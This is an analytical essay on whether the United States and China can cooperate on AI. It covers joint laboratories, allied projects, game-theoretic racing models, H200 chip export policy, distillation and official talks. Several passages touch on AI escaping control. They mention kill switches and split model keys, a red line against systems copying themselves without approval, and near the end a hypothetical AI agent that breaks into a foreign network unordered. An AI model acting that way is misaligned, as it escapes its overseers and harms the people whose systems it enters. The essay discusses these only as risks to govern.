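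Cheating from inside the project is harder to prevent. Goldstein and Salib assumed that the joint laboratory would be the best in the world, but a partner's secret laboratory could use everything the joint one discovered and add its own findings. Suppose agents do the research and A secretly diverts 20 of the pair's 100 chips. The joint model improves with the work of 80 chips, while A's secret model benefits from all 100, provided the two laboratories don't duplicate each other's work. The secret model then improves 25 per cent faster than the one B believes to be the best in the world. Even if both sides diverted a fifth of their own chips, 15 for A and 5 for B, A's secret model would benefit from 95 chips and B's from 85.

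So the laboratory would need inspectors as well as researchers. Barnett thinks some of the inspectors' work would be feasible, because a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and so few people can advance the frontier that others might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. Smuggled chips are harder to trace, and governments may refuse to open military sites. Even a government with nothing to hide faces this problem, because it must prove to its rival that it has no secret programme. The United States and the Soviet Union did accept intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. But if AI agents take over research, a secret project will no longer have to recruit well-known scientists, and rivals will lose one of the better signs that it exists.

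### Projects among allies

Most plans for joint AI projects avoid these difficulties by leaving out the main rival. Some are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share its costs and results. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes starting with European states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries might join later at lower tiers, which would protect sensitive technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) similarly proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies, arguing that none could catch up alone.

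Relative gains should cause little trouble within a group of allies, since its members do not expect to fight one another. They also have a motive to cooperate, which Snidal's model predicts for states that fear falling behind outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states this motive in its plan for an American-led project with allies, arguing that the project could gain a clear lead over a Chinese state project. It lists joint decisions and the sharing of benefits among the disadvantages. For China, such a project would be a larger rival.

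Another model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States founded it with allies in 1964, although it had the technology and money to build a network alone. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from other members. In 1973 it accepted a 40 per cent cap on its share. A leading state can therefore give up some control of a strategic technology. But the United States gave up that control to allies, armed forces kept separate satellites, and a main American aim was a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The Soviets set up a rival network, Intersputnik, which stayed small.

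Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the project, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would together hold 15 per cent. The proposal excludes China as a founder because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse, but China could buy some of the 23 per cent on sale to later members. Even if China bought all of that, the founders would have 67 per cent of the votes, just above the two thirds needed for major decisions.

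The plan addresses the commitment problem between the United States and its allies with safeguards that would make it harder for Washington to take over the project once it had succeeded. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have kill switches for all the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of the founders would be needed to unlock it.

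China would get none of these protections. As a member it would receive profits, the right to buy advanced chips, paid access to some models and a promise that the others would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Profits do not make up for lost strength, and a much stronger coalition could break the promise. China might join anyway, because countries that went on training frontier models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. Lieshout argued against Grieco that a government compares a deal with what will happen if it refuses. But this threat could instead lead China to attack the project.

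Extending the founders' protections to China would make the plan more like the joint laboratory and bring back the leader's objection. A kill switch in Beijing would reassure China that Washington could not seize the project, but it would also let China turn off American data centres in a crisis.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests a simpler arrangement, in which foreigners buy shares in the companies that develop advanced AI. This would suit a country that worries about losing income better than one that fears coercion. The host government could also seize the shares, though the proposal includes measures meant to reduce that risk.

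### Sharing research instead of models

Rivals could cooperate on making AI safe without building it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of research would be least risky to share. It reviews why rivals have cooperated on strategic technologies before, lists four risks, and judges four areas of safety research against them by reasoning about what the work involves. It does not compare the areas' benefits or measure how much any past research helped a rival, so its conclusions are an informed ranking, not an estimate of how large the risks are.

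Joint AI projects could advance AI capabilities everywhere, which would trouble a state that hoped to be the only one to benefit. They could also help a rival more than the state itself, which is the relative-gains problem. Finally, they could expose national secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

| Area | Main concerns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
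| Verification, such as proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a rival's hardware and security, and a partner could build in a hidden way to fake compliance | Well suited |
| Protocols, such as common standards for reporting accidents | Governments may push for standards that favour their own firms | Well suited |
| Infrastructure, such as shared software and computing clusters | The same tools can help build more capable models, and partners can misuse them or tamper with them | Harder |
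| Evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can or will do | Some test methods also make models perform better, and tests of hacking or weapons knowledge may reveal secrets | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues leave room for some cooperation between rivals in the two harder areas. Tests for false or biased answers, for example, reveal little of military value. The researchers also suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make it hard for a partner to hide a back door.

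Both kinds of proposed sharing have Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A better lock made Soviet weapons safer for Americans without making them more destructive. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the two countries tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions, and argues that all countries gain when everyone adopts the same verification technology. In the terms of the earlier models, conversion is low, because a rival can do little with a lock or a seismometer beyond its intended use.

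Some AI safety research also makes models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers less common, but it also makes the model better at doing what users ask. To find out how dangerous a model could be, evaluators need methods that elicit its full ability, but anyone can use the same methods to improve its performance. Researchers found that telling a model to think step by step improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Even a test that doesn't change the model can help a rival measure its progress towards a dangerous ability.

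How sharing a method changes the gap between rivals depends as much on who already knows the method as on what it does. Suppose A is 8 points ahead of B on Epoch AI's capabilities index, or about seven months at the recent pace of progress. If A teaches B a method that A already uses and that raises B's score by 5 points, A's score doesn't change and its lead shrinks to 3 points, or less than three months. If they instead discover a new method together that raises both scores by 5 points, the lead stays at 8 points. A leader worried about relative gains should therefore prefer joint work on unsolved problems to teaching a rival methods it already uses well.

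Bucknall and colleagues may underestimate the risks of shared infrastructure. They think it is unlikely to give a rival a large advantage unnoticed, since every partner has the same tools and can more easily watch how the others use them. But partners can gain unequally from the same tools. If one partner had three times as many chips as the other, software that halved the computing power each experiment needs would free three times as much computing power for that partner. Verification research largely avoids this problem, and it would also have to succeed before either side could trust a joint laboratory.

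### A danger to both sides

If advanced AI might escape human control and kill or disempower everyone, both rivals gain from preventing it. Suppose each side would lose everything it has in such a disaster, and joint research cuts the chance of it by 10 percentage points. Each side's expected gain is then a tenth of what it has, and the balance of power stays the same. Brundage and Werner accept that the United States and China share an interest in survival, but think their interests diverge over outcomes between the best and the worst, where relative gains and the distribution of power matter.

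Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, go further and describe AI competition as a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to do so. They reason that a race requires a prize only one side can enjoy, whereas both countries can use the same model at once. The benefits they see in cooperation are partly commercial and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as a crisis that escalates because one side overestimates the other. They are right that both countries can use the same model, but only one can be ahead. If a government values its lead more than the benefits of cooperation, it faces a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt, even though sharing the model would not limit its own use.

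In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show which beliefs would turn one game into the other. They start with the view that countries should race, score each outcome, and then revise the scores in three steps.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing makes disasters more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
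| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, so the extra danger of racing does not by itself change what either side should do. In the third row, racing is still better if there is any chance that the rival will race, and no worse if there is none. Only the last row is a stag hunt, where a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean the scores only as rankings, so the exact fraction has no special significance. But the order of the steps shows that much of their case depends on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, and therefore on cooperation being possible. Concern about relative gains could undo that step. With Snidal's weight r on the rival's score, the last row becomes a prisoner's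 dilemma again when r is above 0.4.

A state that expects to win a decisive advantage can accept that both sides share a danger and still have a strong reason to race, because the advantage is worth more to it than the risk. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each side, and its probability is 5 per cent if neither side races, 20 per cent if one does and 30 per cent if both do. If only one side races and disaster is avoided, that side gains a lead, and the other loses as much as the lead is worth to the winner. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

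| Outcome for one state | Lead worth 10 | Lead worth 15 | Lead worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| It races alone | −12 | −8 | 20 |
| Both race | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Only its rival races | −28 | −32 | −60 |
| What it should do | Hold back, whatever its rival does | Hold back if its rival probably will | Race, whatever its rival does |

The danger is the same in all three columns, and only the value of the lead changes. In the last column, two governments that both understand the risk accept a 30 per cent chance of disaster, although both would much prefer that neither raced. Reassurance would not help there either, because if one government convinced its rival that it would hold back, the rival would then expect racing to be worth 20 instead of −30.

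Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer partly by doubting that the lead is worth so much. Dominance may require a lead of many model generations rather than one, and a rival can narrow the gap by stealing models or attacking data centres. Very rapid progress would also make it more likely that no human controlled the winning system. They think that no opponent is certain to race and that one state's restraint makes the other's more likely, so they do not say whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to. Their view is plausible in the middle column, where each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other.

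They also mention that human extinction might be far worse than domination by a rival. If the table counted a disaster as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, holding back would be the best choice even when the lead is worth 50. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether leaders see losing to their rival as nearly as bad as extinction. Leaders would also have to believe the probabilities, and a government that thinks it can control its own AI will see a much smaller chance of disaster from its own racing than its rival does.

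Even leaders who agree about a shared danger would have to agree on how to avoid it, and the precautions they choose can shift the balance between them. Suppose A is seven months ahead of B. If both accept a ceiling at the level of A's best model, B can keep training more capable models until it reaches that level, and A loses its lead. If both instead freeze their models where they are, A stays ahead for as long as the freeze lasts. A would therefore prefer the freeze, and B would prefer the ceiling.

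*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the follower, China, has enough leverage to bargain. The United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and has a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if American development continues, and Washington agrees to slow down and let China verify that it has. The agreement might also give China the previous generation of American models or a share of American economic growth. Older models would make China stronger without giving it the lead, so Washington might share them more readily than it would give up half its chips.

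## What the United States and China have done

Since December 2025, the US government has let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China an older model called the H200 while withholding newer ones. Chip sales show fairly clearly how much a government minds a rival's gain, because the seller's country earns money while the buyer's country gains computing power. Joint research, access to AI models and official talks are harder to interpret, since neither side can easily measure what the other gets from them.

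### From a ban to a fee

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had expressed a concern for relative gains more plainly than officials usually do. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible".

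President Trump's administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. It reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. The legal news service JD Supra reports that on 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the two companies could also sell the H200 and a similar AMD chip in return for 25 per cent.

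Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told members of Congress that Trump had asked for 50 per cent of Nvidia's China chip sales, and that he had offered 15 and then accepted 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). In his account, they bargained over the price, not over how much computing power China should have.

The fee resembles a side payment, but an American company pays it, so it does little to correct an imbalance in gains between the two countries. Suppose a chip costs Nvidia 30 to make, sells for 100 and is worth 150 to its Chinese buyer. The United States gains 70 and China gains 50, whether the US government takes 15, 25 or 50 of the 100. A higher fee changes those gains only if Nvidia raises its price or sells fewer chips.

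The United States gains more money from this sale than China does, so the case for refusing depends on how far China can convert its gain into military power. Under the rough condition from the formal models, the United States should sell if s × w × e is below 70/50, or 1.4. If China aimed all of its added military spending at the United States, and the United States had to spend three units to offset each one, the product would be 0.6 if China put a fifth of its gain to military use and 1.5 if it put in half. The United States should sell in the first case and refuse in the second.

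Compounding makes the condition stricter. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a national lead in computing power compounds, because more chips lead to better products, more revenue and more money for research. If so, a chip's value to its buyer today would understate China's eventual gain. If that gain were 100, the product in the condition would have to be below 0.7.

### How much the sales could change

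Officials considered China's gain more closely when they wrote the terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the export rule that took effect on 15 January, limits China's total purchases of a chip to half the number that American customers have received. Exporters must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export. The bureau said it wanted to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

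But the cap applies to each model of chip separately, so it does not control the overall balance of computing power. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power, 30 of them from H200s, and Chinese companies have 10. China may then buy H200s worth 15 units, which raises its total to 25 and cuts the American advantage from ten to one to four to one. This can happen without American companies buying more chips, because the cap counts those they already have. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the American advantage at between nine and twelve to one, criticises the rule for failing to protect it, and estimates that the rule could allow 2 million sales. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, gives a figure of up to 1 million.

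The Institute for Progress has estimated how unlimited H200 sales would affect the computing power each country adds in 2026. It has made a separate estimate for the B30A, a reduced version of one of Nvidia's newer chips.

| What the United States lets China buy | New American computing power for each unit of new Chinese computing power |
|---|---|
| Nothing (H200 estimate) | 21 to 49 |
| Unlimited H200s | 1.2 to 6.7 |
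| Nothing (B30A estimate) | 31 |
| B30As | less than 4 |
| B30As and similar chips from all American makers, at the highest volumes | about 0.9 |

These figures assume that China buys as many American chips as it can, and that Huawei, its main chipmaker, cannot meet demand at home. American chips would then add to China's total instead of replacing Huawei's. Lieshout found that Grieco's theory lacked this comparison with what would happen without a deal. Here the comparison strengthens the case for refusing to sell, because China could not get most of the gain elsewhere.

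The United States has approved the sale to China of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies asked to sell, or about a quarter, according to records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals came between December 2025 and May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were added only after their licences had been approved.

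### Why Washington sold

A government worried about direct misuse would focus on screening every buyer, because even a few thousand chips in a weapons laboratory could do harm. One worried about a relative gain would focus on limiting the total number sold. The January rule includes some screening and some limits on the total, but neither worry explains why Washington relaxed the ban.

| Explanation | What fits it | What does not |
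|---|---|---|
| Concern about China's relative gain | The 2022 ban, the cap, and the controls that still cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips | A fee that leaves China's gain much the same, and a cap that ignores the overall ratio |
| Fear of direct military misuse | The screening of buyers | Approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list |
| Lobbying by Nvidia | Months of lobbying by Huang before the January rule | The controls on Blackwell, which Nvidia could also sell |
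| Revenue and trade diplomacy | The fee, and a decision that followed trade talks with Xi Jinping | The 2022 ban, which gave up revenue |

The relative-gains explanation therefore fits the original ban well but the later sales badly. Nvidia had a strong reason to lobby, since Huang valued the Chinese market at about $100 billion a year. China had also shown in 2025 that it could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. A government that still worries about a rival's gain in chips may accept it to avoid a larger loss elsewhere.

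Members of Congress from both parties have acted as if their sensitivity coefficient, k, were higher than the president's. When the administration agreed to the 15 per cent deal, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, objected that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips", and Brian Mast, a Republican, published the licensing records. A single k for the United States would leave out this disagreement, as it would have left out the one between the Commerce and Defense Departments over the FSX fighter.

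### Why Beijing turned most of the chips away

China has limited imports of chips that the United States was willing to sell it, which at first seems stranger than the American offer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve large imports. Washington had licensed about that many by May. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

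Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Beijing was therefore giving up a real gain, as the test for relative-gains motives requires.

China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips seems to come from fear of dependence, not from concern that Nvidia or the American government would profit. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, which follows the Chinese debate, many people in China feared that buying H200s would again make the country's AI development depend on a supply that Washington could cut at will. This is a commitment problem, because no American president can guarantee that the next one will keep selling. Trump's administration had already stopped and restarted sales of the H20 within three months. The destructiveness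 of war does little to reduce this kind of leverage.

Beijing also had a reason that involves compounding, because chipmakers improve by making chips and an order that goes to Nvidia is one that Huawei doesn't get. AI Frontiers puts the H200's processing power about 32 per cent above that of Huawei's 910C. If the extra orders improved Huawei's chips by an extra 10 per cent a year, that would make up the difference in about three years. This may be optimistic, because Huawei expects to improve more slowly than Nvidia. But the reasoning would explain the policy that Chinese officials reportedly described to companies in July, of allowing limited numbers of H200s for training models and favouring Chinese chips for running them. Nvidia's chips are hardest to replace in training, and running finished models would still give Huawei a large market.

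American officials who favoured the sales reasoned similarly. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cites a remark by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that China was rejecting the H200 and outfoxing American strategy. If the strategy was to keep China dependent on American chips, both governments judged the deal by its effect on their later positions. Both would have profited from large sales, but they had opposing interests in whether China became more dependent.

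The sales have so far changed the balance much less than the estimates indicated was possible. A few companies with 10,000 chips each would add tens of thousands, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that closing much of the gap with the largest American companies would take millions. It also found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, while official Nvidia exports were paused. Both those who warned that sales would erase the American lead and those who hoped sales would hold back Huawei expected Beijing to buy more than it did.

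### Joint research

After the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, the number of papers their scientists wrote together rose almost every year for decades. It peaked around 2020 and has since fallen, partly because the pandemic closed laboratories and borders, and partly because of the China Initiative. Under that program, the US Justice Department prosecuted researchers between 2018 and 2022, often for concealing Chinese funding or posts.

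Some of the clearest damage was in medicine and biology, although a decline driven by fear of conversion should have hit fields with military uses hardest. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists' Chinese ties in 2018, American life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than similar scientists with partners elsewhere. The investigators were looking for undisclosed payments and misuse of confidential grant applications, so concern about cheating explains the investigations better than concern about relative gains.

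The renewed science and technology agreement is closer to what Grieco would predict. The two governments first signed it in 1979. In December 2024 they extended it for five years but limited it to basic research, excluding critical and emerging technologies such as AI. They also strengthened its terms on sharing data and added protections for visiting researchers. If Washington had feared only that China would withhold data or mistreat visitors, those terms should have been enough to keep AI in the agreement. The exclusion suggests that Washington also worried about what China could do with honestly shared results. Domestic politics could also explain it, since Republicans in Congress wanted to end the agreement and a narrow version was easier to defend.

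Other limits have mixed motives. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students with links to institutions that support China's armed forces, in a direct attempt to prevent China from converting gains into military power. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health cut Chinese institutions off from its restricted databases of genetic and health records, but concerns about privacy and misuse are at least as important in that case. China also reduced foreign access to its main database of academic papers in 2023.

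China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that research on how to govern AI intensified while cooperation on policy broke down. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met regularly since 2019 and have published a shared glossary of AI terms, which they updated in January 2026. Scientists from both countries met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five red lines for AI, including that systems should not copy themselves without human approval. In Singapore in 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed a list of research priorities for AI safety.

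This work is mostly of a kind that Bucknall and colleagues considered safe to share, since a glossary adds little to any country's military power. That may explain why the work survived. But private foundations paid for much of it, and it did not need the American government's approval. China Focus notes that it has had little influence on policy in Washington, and that Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or the state's. So the two governments tolerate this research, which is weaker evidence than if they had chosen to fund it.

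### Copying American models and using Chinese ones

The dispute over distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) is about diffusion. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

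They have a point, because developers everywhere use distillation and no law forbids the practice itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones, so a company that distils them without permission may be breaking a contract. The complaint is therefore partly about cheating. The American companies also have an ordinary commercial motive, since they would lose sales to a cheap imitation from any country.

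Neither motive fully explains why security agencies took up the matter and named only Chinese companies. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. People familiar with the Chinese developers called it one cause among several. If the official is right, distillation greatly affects the size of the American lead. In the earlier example, halving diffusion alone doubled that lead. A government that worries about relative gains would want to stop distillation even if Chinese companies paid the full price for every answer. On this evidence, Washington probably would too.

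American companies, in turn, use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, capable and easy to modify. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on the practice. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples.

American companies plainly gain from free Chinese models, and the Chinese developers earn little from the downloads. The chairmen nevertheless want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they warn that companies would need years to remove them later. A larger Chinese gain cannot explain their objection, which is closer to Beijing's objection to the H200, that a deal now may create dependence later. The objection is weaker here because nobody can take back a model that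 a company has already downloaded. If cut off, the company would lose only future versions, though any hidden flaw in its copy would remain.

China's willingness to give its models away is hard to reconcile with a strict relative-gains theory, under which Beijing would keep them from American companies. But a developer that is behind gives up less by sharing. The best American laboratories already have better models, so a free Chinese model helps American users without extending the American lead at the frontier. It also attracts customers and outside programmers to the Chinese developer. Such releases would be harder to reconcile with the theory if a Chinese company took the lead and still gave away its best model.

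### Official talks

The two governments have agreed most easily on measures that don't require either to give the other anything useful. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by scholars at Tsinghua, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace the official talks on AI to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

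That statement has no means of verification, and a foreign government could hardly inspect another's nuclear command system to check it. If mistrust over cheating always prevented agreement, the two leaders would not have made it. They probably could because each gave up so little. Neither government wanted to let software start a nuclear war, so neither gained on the other by promising not to. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua scholars, thinks that a lack of trust and the difficulty of verification are obstacles to a more detailed agreement on nuclear systems, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects.

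The talks then lapsed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart them. Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that during Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the dialogue had begun.

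Xinhua's account of the terms includes no joint research, no shared models and no limit on what either country may build. Relative-gains theory would predict such a narrow scope, but fear of cheating would also produce one, because the two sides can exchange views without relying on each other's promises. Domestic politics better explains the timing of the talks, which stopped around a change of president and resumed when both leaders wanted a calmer relationship and a trade agreement.

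A government can also want talks because it is worried about its position. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials believe the meetings give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably learn about American advances and vulnerabilities in the same way. If each side hopes to learn more than it reveals, both will attend but say little.

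The incident channel requires the two countries to disclose more. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into a network in the other without anyone ordering it to. A quick explanation could stop the victim from treating the break-in as an attack, which would benefit both countries. But a convincing explanation might have to include what the agent can do and how its developer lost control of it. The country with the more capable models would usually have more to reveal, so it would have more reason to report late or leave out details.
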